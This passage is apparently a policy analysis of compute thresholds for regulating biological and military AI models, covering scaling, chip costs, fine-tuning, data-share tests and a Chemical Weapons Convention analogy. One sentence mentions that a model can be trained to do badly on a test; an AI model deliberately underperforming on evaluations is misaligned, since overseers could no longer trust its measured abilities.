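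A language model can also gain biological abilities without any biological training data, by operating a biological tool that someone else built. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on language models can already carry out initial interactions with such tools, which could help people who lack the expertise to use them. A threshold applied to one model at a time covers neither the language model, which has little biological data, nor the tool, which may have little compute.

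### Does compute predict hazard?

In a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit partnership of researchers, Rivera argues that regulators should stop using compute thresholds for biological models. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, exceeded the 10^23 threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins not found in nature, used less than a four-hundredth of that amount of compute. Rivera considers designing new proteins potentially more hazardous than predicting structures, so on this view the order covered the less worrying of the two models.

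Rivera's other example is GEMME, a lightweight model with a handful of easily understood parameters. On ProteinGym, a public set of tests, it ranked tenth of 72 models at predicting the effects of mutations, ahead of some much larger protein models. This is weaker evidence, because a good score on ProteinGym is little indication of whether a model is dangerous.

The threshold's failure to cover RFdiffusion is harder to excuse. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes new work in which researchers used RFdiffusion to design proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as therapeutic antibodies do. Lowering the threshold enough to include RFdiffusion would also bring in more than half of the models with known compute in the survey by Ruiz Serra and colleagues, most of them presumably harmless, because RFdiffusion used slightly less compute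 than the median model.

Biological models do improve somewhat with more compute. xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed Meta's smaller ESM2-15B on most of the tests its developers ran. But NTI also reports that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks, and that the large models struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, one of the abilities that most worry biosecurity experts. In its newer survey, Epoch AI judges that the availability and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

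A better test of Rivera's objection would be to rate many tools for danger and then look up their compute. RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain have done the first step, examining 57 state-of-the-art biological tools for a Global Risk Index. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be assessed case by case. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

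The index scores tools on their capabilities, maturity and availability, and leaves out training compute. Epoch AI's databases record compute, where it is known, but don't rate danger. Nobody appears to have publicly combined the two, so the number of Red tools below the 10^23 threshold is unknown, though there are signs that it is high. Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation of the index, that developers can build many such tools with modest compute and open data. Over 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source.

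Rivera would replace compute thresholds with capability tests. An agency would define dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus that can replicate, and test finished models for them. Rivera admits that few suitable tests exist. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's newer survey came with any reported risk evaluation, and two-thirds of those were general-purpose language models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) found that developers' test results are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

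These gaps are the main argument for keeping compute as an easy-to-apply first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that evaluations make a poor primary threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. *Beyond Training* (2026) keeps compute as a "useful pre-screen", followed by other controls once a model exists.

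A compute threshold works as a filter only if most dangerous models exceed it. That is a reasonable assumption for general-purpose language models, since broad ability has mostly come with large training runs. But a biological tool like RFdiffusion falls below the threshold, so nothing prompts anyone to evaluate it. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would bring in so many harmless tools that the filter would no longer save much work.

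The 10^23 threshold makes more sense as a way to find the few very large, versatile biological models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* proposes government evaluations for biological models whose risks are comparable to those of frontier systems, and says very few are likely to qualify. Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 model are natural candidates, and the threshold covers both.

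Even here, the threshold misses an important group, models fine-tuned from earlier ones. These make up about one in five models in Epoch AI's newer survey, and developers built 58 of them on Meta's ESM-2 family, far more than on any other base model. ESM-2 itself falls below 10^23 operations, so nearly all of these 58 would stay below the threshold even if the base model's compute counted towards their totals.

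### Using the record in other fields

Anyone drafting a threshold for targeting or cyber models would benefit from first listing the models in that field, with the compute each used and how dangerous each is. Biology still lacks such a list. A compute threshold can separate out the worrying models if they cluster at the top of the compute range, as general-purpose language models tend to. If they sit near the median, like RFdiffusion, the rule has to select models by their data or purpose instead.

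Outsiders could compile much of this list for biology from published papers. Even there, Epoch AI says it has limited insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build in-house, and defence ministries publish far less. But each government in a negotiation can privately check how much compute its own useful models took, which Epoch AI could not do. If its best targeting model took 10^20 operations, it will know that a cap at 10^23 would not limit the other side's targeting models much either.

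The Galactica case is a reason not to make a low threshold depend on what makes up most of the training data. A ministry that wanted to avoid a rule on models trained "primarily" on exploit code could add ordinary text until the code fell below half. The extra training would cost money, but the ministry might want a model that understands ordinary text anyway. A threshold on domain compute would prevent this, because adding text does not reduce the number of operations spent on the code. But inspectors would have to know how the developer divided the training between code and text.

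Growth forecasts also call for caution. In 2024, a drafter relying on the trend of 8 to 10 times a year might have written a threshold that rose automatically at that rate. Starting from 10^23 at the date of the order, it would have reached between 1.5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 by February 2025. The largest ESM3, released in June 2024, would have fallen below the threshold by then, and Evo 2 would have only just exceeded it. A threshold that the parties reviewed against actual models would have changed much less, though under a treaty they would have to agree on every change.

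A cap of 10^23 operations would have forbidden training AlphaFold 3, while the order required at most a report. But a state could have trained more than 400 models the size of RFdiffusion with the compute the cap allows for one model.

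## Choosing the compute figure for a domain

Heim and Koessler set two conditions for giving a field its own compute threshold. Models' ability in the field, and with it the risk, has to rise reliably with training compute, and the actors able to reach the threshold have to be few enough to oversee. A drafter should check both conditions before choosing a threshold, because no threshold will work well in a field that fails either one.

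### Whether ability rises with compute

Heim and Koessler applied their conditions to biology and were unsure whether the field met them. They separated narrow tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, from large models trained on a lot of sequence data, such as ESM3. Researchers had not established scaling laws for the narrow tools, and data quality mattered much more than it does for general-purpose models. The narrow tools also took roughly a hundredth of the compute, so many laboratories could build them. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold could make sense for the large sequence models, though there was little research on how those scale either. Executive Order 14110 applied one compute threshold to both kinds.

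A government can run this check on its own military models. It would train a series of vehicle-recognition models on the same images, each with ten times the compute of the last, and score them on the same task. If the error rate keeps falling up to 10^22 operations, compute matters in that field. If the error rate levels off at 10^20, a cap of 10^23 would not restrain anyone.

The score has to be measured on the military task itself, because a lower average error does not guarantee greater practical ability. Heim and Koessler cite tasks on which larger models did worse, although on some of these, performance improved again at still larger sizes. Risk also depends on who has the model and how well others can defend themselves. A more accurate vehicle classifier could make strikes deadlier or spare more bystanders.

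Some fields have too little data for compute to matter much. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that a language model makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. By the formula for training compute, a run of 10^23 operations at that ratio would produce a model with 29 billion parameters and need 580 billion tokens. An agency with only 5 billion tokens of specialist text would use just 7.5 × 10^18 operations at the same ratio. It could use more compute by training a larger model or repeating the text, but with diminishing returns. A cap of 10^23 operations would not constrain such an agency if it trained from scratch.

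### How many actors can reach it

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 per day. The rental costs below use $1.80 per chip per hour, which Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 and called optimistic.

| Training compute | Chip-days | One way to do it | Chip rental |
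| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | 290 | 8 chips for 36 days | $12,500 |
| 10^23 | 2,900 | 100 chips for 29 days | $125,000 |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 1,000 chips for 29 days | $1.25 million |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 3,000 chips for 96 days | $12.5 million |
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 30,000 chips for 96 days | $125 million |

These costs leave out staff and test runs. Heim and Koessler's own figure for 10^26 operations is $70 million, which implies that the chips run much closer to their rated speed.

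Newer chips shorten all these times. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, 100 B200s would reach 10^23 operations in 13 days, and eight would reach 10^22 in 16 days.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and developers increasingly train in 8-bit formats. This usually doubles a chip's speed, but on Nvidia's new Rubin chips it multiplies it by 4.4, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Heim and Koessler recommend counting all operations alike so that a rule still works when hardware changes. Under that rule, an inspector who knows only how many Rubin chips a site has and how long they ran could misjudge the number of operations by more than a factor of four. A treaty that relies on chip records should specify which number format inspectors must assume.

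A domestic regulator with a threshold of 10^23 would have to oversee anyone with $125,000 to spend. A treaty would have few, known signatories, but each could run many projects that inspectors would have to find. A hundred chips would be easy to overlook in a large commercial data centre. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would reach 10^23 in about six months. With a threshold of 10^22, inspectors would be looking for a single eight-chip server that ran for five weeks.

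### Working back from the danger

Once both conditions are checked, the drafter can look for a number. Heim and Koessler would start from the risk, ask which models could pose it, and find the compute at which such models begin to appear. They would judge those models as people use them, after fine-tuning and other improvements, and allow for improvements that nobody has made yet. To account for this, they suggest lowering the threshold by about a factor of ten.

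Suppose the least compute-intensive model a government wants to prevent took 10^23 operations to train. A tenfold safety margin lowers the threshold to 10^22, which one server can reach. The margin makes sense for frontier language models, where it would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and still cover only well-funded developers. In a field where dangerous models are small, it makes the rule very hard to enforce.

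Heim and Koessler also hold that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. A ban is the strictest requirement, so by their reasoning the cap should be high, but the safety margin requires a low one. Negotiators could use two figures, as the MIRI draft does for AI in general, with reporting and inspection above the lower figure and a ban above the higher one. States would then have to tolerate some dangerous models between the two, but inspectors would have a right to examine them.

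### Whether the base model counts

Few military fields have 580 billion tokens of their own, so many specialist models will start from a general-purpose model. The drafter has to decide whether to count the operations used to train that base model.

By the formula, training a base model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. Training it further on 5 billion specialist tokens takes 2.4 × 10^20, one three-thousandth as many, and an eight-chip server could do that in under a day. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a cybersecurity model from 2025, has roughly these proportions. Cisco built it by training the openly released 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 further on cybersecurity text.

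If the base model's compute counts, this model's total is about seven times a threshold of 10^23. Every other specialist model built on the same base would also exceed the threshold, even if the developer added only a few pages of text. To stay below it, a developer would need a much smaller base, such as one with 1 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 9 × 10^22. If the base model's compute does not count, the specialist model's total is about one four-hundredth of the threshold. Its developer would need 2 trillion specialist tokens to reach the threshold, so almost no fine-tuned model would be covered.

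Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pretraining compute, which suits rules that place most duties on the developer of the base model. They point out that scaling laws describe pretraining compute. They also knew of only one case in which a developer had used more than about 14% as much compute in fine-tuning as in pretraining. That case was Swift, a system that flies racing drones, which used about twice as much compute in fine-tuning as in pretraining. In a military agreement, the party that needs monitoring is often the one that adds the specialist training, and it may have had no part in developing the base model.

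Another possibility is a separate threshold for further training. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as new if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and as a derivative of the original if it was fine-tuned with fewer. The MIRI draft also has a separate limit for further training, 10^23 operations. To cover the cybersecurity example, that limit would have to be near 10^20, or three chip-days, which inspectors could not enforce by monitoring chips.

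The least bad choice is probably to count the base model's training compute, but only for models with more than a stated minimum of specialist training data. A few pages of text would then not trigger the rule, but 5 billion tokens would. In practice, the amount of specialist data, rather than compute, would decide most cases. Applying the rule would also require knowing how much compute was used to train the base model. Developers of open models often publish enough to calculate this, but the leading laboratories usually keep their figures secret.

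### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and compute spent at use

Whether to count later training matters more now than when Heim and Koessler wrote. In reinforcement learning, a form of later training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. This method suits military tasks that a computer can score, such as breaking into a simulated network.

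Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model makes 10 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each and learns from all of them. Generating them takes 3.2 × 10^21 operations and learning from them takes 9.6 × 10^21, for a total of about 1.3 × 10^22, over 50 times the compute of the specialist training above. A rule that counts only pretraining would miss all of this compute, and one that counts only the learning would miss the quarter used to generate attempts.

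Simulators also use compute. When a developer trains a small drone-control model in simulation, calculating the physics may take more operations than running the model. Such models will appear to need very little compute if a rule excludes simulation, but including it will count a lot of ordinary engineering software as AI training.

Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, raises a similar problem. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate it. Generating 5 billion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 10^21 operations, four times as many as training the 8-billion-parameter model on them. If a treaty left this compute out, a state near the cap could use its compute to generate and filter better training data, then train on a small, high-quality selection.

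The compute used to run a model is harder to include. A single request takes very little, but according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the total over a widely used model's life can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Reasoning models can also do better on a problem by working on it for longer. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests taking this compute into account. A training cap can't easily include it, because nobody knows during training how long a model will run or how many copies the owner will make. A state could run thousands of copies of a modest hacking model for weeks. A training cap would come closer to limiting what a targeting model on a missile can do, because that model has only the onboard chip and a few seconds to run.

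### How a fixed figure ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* includes an estimate, now a few years old, that these gains are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, for both language models and image classifiers. In the December 2026 forum thread, Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. If that gain took a year, the pace would be slightly faster than in the older estimate.

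The table applies these rates to a threshold of 10^23 that stays fixed for three years. Its last row is hypothetical.

| Algorithmic progress | Gain in three years | A 10^23 run then equals this much compute today | Threshold needed to hold ability constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every nine months | 16 times | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Tripling every year | 27 times | 2.7 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^21 |
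| Doubling every six months | 64 times | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^21 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, three years after signing, a 10^23 cap would permit models that would have needed sixteen times as much compute when it was signed. Chips are also getting cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Over the same three years, the two trends together would cut the cost of matching today's 10^23 model from $125,000 to about $2,900.

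These estimates come from language and image models, and nobody knows whether they hold for models of radar signals or intercepted messages. Some improvements also work best on large models. A military field could therefore progress more slowly than the table suggests, or faster if a state finds much better data.

Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold might need to fall. It might need to fall more slowly if defences improve, since a model of a given ability would then be less dangerous, or if experience shows that models above the threshold are harmless. A falling threshold also covers more and more small developers, which is a reason to raise it instead. Cheaper chips increase the number of people who can afford a given amount of compute, but they don't make that amount more dangerous.

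A regulator can keep a threshold current in two ways. It can revise a fixed figure, ideally after reviewing it every few months, or it can tie the figure to the largest existing model. The second method works for reporting requirements but doesn't work for a cap. If nobody may train a model larger than the current largest, the figure never rises, and it doesn't fall when algorithms improve either. Using this method for military models would also require states to reveal the size of their largest model.

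A treaty could instead schedule reductions in advance, such as halving the cap every nine months unless the parties agree to stop. This default would prevent a state that benefits from the old cap from blocking every revision. But forecasts of compute growth in biology went wrong within about a year, so the parties would need some way to correct the schedule. Reductions also favour states that trained early, because they would keep models trained under the old cap while newcomers would have to train theirs under the lower one.

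California's legislators anticipated some of this ageing. In *California SB 53* (2025), they found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation. About a year later, lawmakers in Washington were arguing over a lower figure.

### The dispute over 10^25

The AI company Anthropic had supported SB 53 and its 10^26 threshold as a starting point, but from June 2026 it recommended 10^25 for large developers. In October, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices to show what its proposals would look like as law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

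David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the figure in a post on X on 17 October, asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

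Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter urging Congress to regulate frontier AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside the company. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said the proposed threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models. Smaller firms and independent developers would face costs that large laboratories could more easily afford.

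Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, published figures on 4 December that weaken the comparison. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with considerably fewer, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed recent gains largely to better algorithms and said progress could speed up as AI took over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grew little. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 figure alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

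On the forum, backslashN called this bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute, and noted McCandlish's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. Without that clarification, the models might have stayed below 10^26 only because Anthropic had left later training out of the count. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed.

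Nesov was more cautious, because "most" models might not include Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, which may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26. If that is right, matching it with the newer methods would still take about 10^26 operations, or 30,000 H100s running for three months, and a treaty could still use compute to keep states from secretly training a model at Fable's level, at least for now.

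Sacks and McCandlish can both be right. The largest models may be near 10^27 operations, while other models that advance the frontier take less than a tenth of that. For those models, Sacks's hundredfold gap shrinks to less than tenfold. His point about small companies still holds, since 10^25 operations cost around $12.5 million to rent and will cost less each year. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That belief is hard to check, because Anthropic can't see its rivals' figures and most of its own aren't public.

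Negotiators setting a military cap would face the same problem, with more at stake. The American debate went on for months before a company volunteered a rough upper limit on its training compute, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing even this had a competitive downside. A defence ministry that revealed how little compute its best model needed would show rivals that they could build one too.

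### Other measures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, so a limit based on loss would become outdated more slowly.

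In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss figures. He finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning, which includes much of their skill at science and writing code. It also can't serve as a common measure for military models, because the loss of a model trained on radar images can't be compared with that of a language model.

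"Effective compute" adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, each operation counts double. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, since researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use or when to measure it, and checking the result could expose a developer's secrets. A government could still use it privately to estimate how far a proposed cap would fall behind as algorithms improve.

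### The case for compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to danger and that thresholds based on it may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges existing rules, which use thresholds mainly as a first filter. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a platform doesn't become dangerous at exactly that size.

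Transformer, an AI newsletter, argues that critics of compute thresholds rarely consider the drawbacks of the alternatives. If regulators dropped compute and judged models by dangerous ability alone, someone would have to test every new model. Large companies could afford thousands of such tests, but many start-ups could not. Other simple filters, such as the number of users or a model's demonstrated impact, are worse because they are known only after release and don't track ability as well as compute does.

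The same article says thresholds are best suited to dangers that no current model poses but a larger one soon might. New abilities in language models have tended to appear first in the largest training runs, and several companies have reached similar levels of ability at around the same time with similar amounts of compute. Regulators can set the figure just above the compute used for the current generation, test any model that exceeds it, and raise the figure if they find nothing alarming.

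Compute is also hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test, but using less compute with the same algorithm produces a weaker model. Rival states could also let inspectors count chips in places where they would never let them read files.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, seemed to weaken the case for compute thresholds in 2024 because it gained so much from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Transformer answers that lawmakers can count that compute too, or extend the rule to any model as capable as those above the threshold, though it calls the extension "a bit of a fudge". The extension would work even less well between states, because each side would dispute the other's test results.

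A domain-specific threshold keeps some of these advantages. Operations are still easier to count than abilities, and a low figure still excludes the smallest runs. But the argument that new abilities appear first in the largest models depends on the scaling condition. Narrow biological tools may not meet that condition, and few outsiders can check whether military models do.

Transformer also dismisses the worry that developers would train in secret, because it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This argument applies less well to a military model trained with 10^23 operations, because training costs $125,000 and the developer is a ministry with its own data centres and a legal right to keep secrets.

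## Defining which training data counts

A domain-specific threshold needs a data test as well as a compute figure, so that everyone knows which models the figure applies to. The word "primarily" in Executive Order 14110, if it means more than half, sets one of four tests a drafter could use:

| Test | What it covers | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority share: over half the training data is domain data | Specialist models | General-purpose models that also contain a great deal of domain data |
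| Lower fixed share, such as 10% | Specialist models and many mixed ones | The largest general-purpose models, in which even a huge domain dataset is a small share |
| Absolute amount, such as 10 billion tokens of domain data | Any model trained on that much, whatever else is in the mix | Models trained on a little very good data |
| List of named datasets or data types | Any model trained on a listed item | New, renamed or unlisted data |

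### How extra text changes the result

Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of protein sequences. By the formula, this takes 4.8 × 10^23 operations. All the data is biological, so the model is covered by a threshold of 10^23 operations that applies when most of the training data is biological. Now suppose the developer keeps all the protein data and adds 2.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Training takes 9.8 × 10^23 operations, about twice as many, but the biological share falls to 49% and the threshold no longer covers the model.

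Domain compute (6 × N × domain tokens) stays at 4.8 × 10^23 operations with or without the text.

A lower share threshold makes the gap more expensive to exploit. At the chip rental price assumed in the previous section, the extra 2.1 trillion tokens would cost about $630,000. Reducing the share to 10% would take 18 trillion tokens of text and cost $5.4 million, and reducing it to 1% would take 198 trillion tokens and cost $59 million.

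But a low share can also cover ordinary models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched a large web dataset for terms connected with biological threats, such as "pathogen", and found two or more of them in 8.42% of documents. A rule that set the share at 5% and identified domain data by keyword would therefore cover almost any model trained on the web. In a smaller dataset for the last stage of training, the keyword search flagged 9.36% of documents, but only 4.96% remained flagged after a trained classifier reviewed them. The same data can fall above or below a 5% threshold, depending on how the developer measures it.

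Domain compute has a different weakness, because it depends on the size of the model. If a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and 20 billion of those tokens are hacking material, the domain compute is 1.2 × 10^23 operations. A threshold of 10^23 operations would cover this model even though the domain share is only 0.1%. But a developer could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens of hacking material and stay below the threshold. An absolute limit on data is a useful addition for small models that have to fit on a drone.

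An absolute limit has to specify whether repeated data counts each time it is used. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on 305 million tokens in two passes over the same dataset, so only about 150 million were distinct, but domain compute counts both passes.

Lists of databases are easy to apply, but they become outdated and developers can get around them. According to Epoch AI, the DNA database GenBank grew by 31% between 2022 and 2023, and the main protein databases overlap heavily. Scientists derive most protein sequences by translating DNA, so a developer could rebuild much of a listed protein database from an unlisted DNA one. Naming a type of data avoids these problems, but a type can be too broad. The biological clause counted a yeast protein the same as one from a dangerous virus. In UniProt's main database, 97% of the entries come from cellular organisms such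 as animals, plants and bacteria, and only 2% come from viruses, not all of which cause disease.

### Counting DNA, images, code and synthetic data

Tokens are a poor common unit for measuring training data because developers choose how to divide up their data. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) reports that Evo 2 treats each letter of DNA as a token, while GENERator groups the letters in sixes. GENERator's 386 billion letters of training data therefore come to about 64 billion tokens.

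This choice can decide whether a threshold applies. Suppose a developer trains the 40-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion letters of DNA and 1 trillion tokens of text. If each letter is one token, the domain share is 67% and the domain compute is 4.8 × 10^23 operations. If each token is a block of six letters, the share falls to 25% and the domain compute to 8 × 10^22, which is below the threshold. The model performs fewer operations on the DNA in the second case, so it may learn less from it, but probably not six times less. A drafter could guard against this by also limiting the amount of raw data, measured in letters for DNA, pixels for images, bytes for code and seconds for radio signals.

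Many image models cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens, and the same scene at twice the resolution gives 784. Counting pictures instead of tokens doesn't help much, since an hour of drone video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, most nearly identical. For the compute half of the rule, a developer can measure the operations for one training example and multiply by the number of domain examples and the number of passes. This method also works for models that don't fit the 6 × N × D formula.

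The amount of domain data in code and text depends on how finely a developer sorts it. If 100 tokens in a 1,000-token news article are about medicine, a developer could count 1,000 domain tokens, 100 or none. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, sorted individual tokens with a small model that uses the words on both sides. They note that a word like "virus" can belong to virology or to computer security, depending on context. On a combined measure of missed items and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, their token classifier scored 0.894 and their document classifier scored 0.941. Exploit code is probably harder to sort than medical text, because network administrators use many of the same tools as attackers.

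Synthetic data can make up most of a count. Epoch AI lists about 213,000 protein structures determined by experiment and nearly a billion predicted by AI models, so a rule that counted only experimental structures would miss almost all of this data. A simpler approach is to classify data by its content, regardless of how it was produced, so that a simulated radar image of a tank counts the same as a real one.

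Deliberately false material may also need to count. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to include errors, hoping that training on them would suppress hazardous knowledge. The training often raised their models' test scores instead. They suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models find shortcuts in the test, so the models may not have learned anything dangerous. Still, a drafter shouldn't exempt rewritten material on the assumption that it is useless.

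### Quantities and mixtures in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical arms control has faced similar problems for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry uses them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) conducts the convention's inspections.

Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents such as sarin. A state may make small amounts for permitted purposes such as research, and inspectors check that the total at its single small-scale facility does not exceed 1 tonne. For the other schedules, the text published by the OPCW requires a state to declare a plant site above one quantity and opens the site to routine inspection above a higher one. Two later OPCW decisions exempt some mixtures: *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations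 of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000) and *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009).

| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above | Mixtures exempt from declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 2A\* (the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 kg | 10 kg | Up to 1%; up to 10% if the year's amount is below 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Up to 1%; up to 10% if the year's amount is below 1 tonne |
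| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Up to 30% |
| Schedule 3 (such as phosgene, used to make plastics) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Up to 30% |

The declaration quantity for BZ is 30,000 times lower than for phosgene. A military agreement could likewise set a much lower threshold for models trained on working exploit code than for those trained on general writing about computer security. It could also adopt the convention's gap between declaration and inspection. British guidance for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), describes the Schedule 2 declaration quantities as one-tenth of the inspection levels. For models, declaration might start at 10^22 operations of domain compute and inspection at 10^23.

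Whether a mixture must be declared depends on the amount and concentration of the listed chemical, not the weight of the whole mixture. This resembles a domain-compute test combined with a share test, whereas Executive Order 14110 combined a share test with total compute. Under a rule modelled on the one for Schedule 2A, the 40-billion-parameter model would still need a declaration after the developer added the text, because 49% is far above the 10% limit.

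The exemption for mixtures of 1% or less applies however large the amount is. For a model trained with just under 10^26 operations, 1% is nearly 10^24, about ten times the biological threshold in the order. The exemption is safe only if the domain threshold is at least a hundredth of the general cap. For example, with a general cap of 10^25 and a domain threshold of 10^23, no permitted model with a 1% share could exceed the domain threshold, so its developer could skip the calculation.

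The convention treats diluted chemicals more leniently partly because someone has to extract them before using them. It requires declarations for weak mixtures only where "ease of recovery" and total weight pose a risk. A developer can train on domain data without separating it from the rest, so dilution is a weaker reason for exempting a model. People can also copy data, unlike chemicals, so the amount a state has in storage is a poor measure, and a data rule has to count how much data goes into training.

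The convention's quantities apply to a plant's activity over a year, so a producer can't avoid them by working in small batches. A developer could avoid a per-model threshold by splitting training across several smaller models. Adding up a site's domain compute over a year would prevent this, since twelve runs of 10^22 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^23.

The member states took years to agree on the mixture rules. They settled the easier cases in 2000 and asked the OPCW's scientific advisers to study Schedule 2A. The advisers reported in 2001, but the states didn't reach a decision until December 2009. In July 2025, OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) was still asking governments whether they had put the decision into national law. Negotiators would find it harder to agree on what makes a piece of code offensive, because chemists can at least agree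 on what a molecule is and measure its concentration.

### Whether leaving data out limits ability

A data test is worth this effort only if models do worse at a task when trained without the relevant data. Researchers have tested this by training similar models from scratch, some on a full dataset and some on one without a particular subject.

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. By the formula, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. Their stronger filter removed every document with two or more terms from the keyword list. They tested the models on questions about topics such as dual-use virology, after dropping many that a model could guess from the answer choices alone. Always picking the longest answer had scored 46% on the original test. When the choices weren't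 shown together, the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities.

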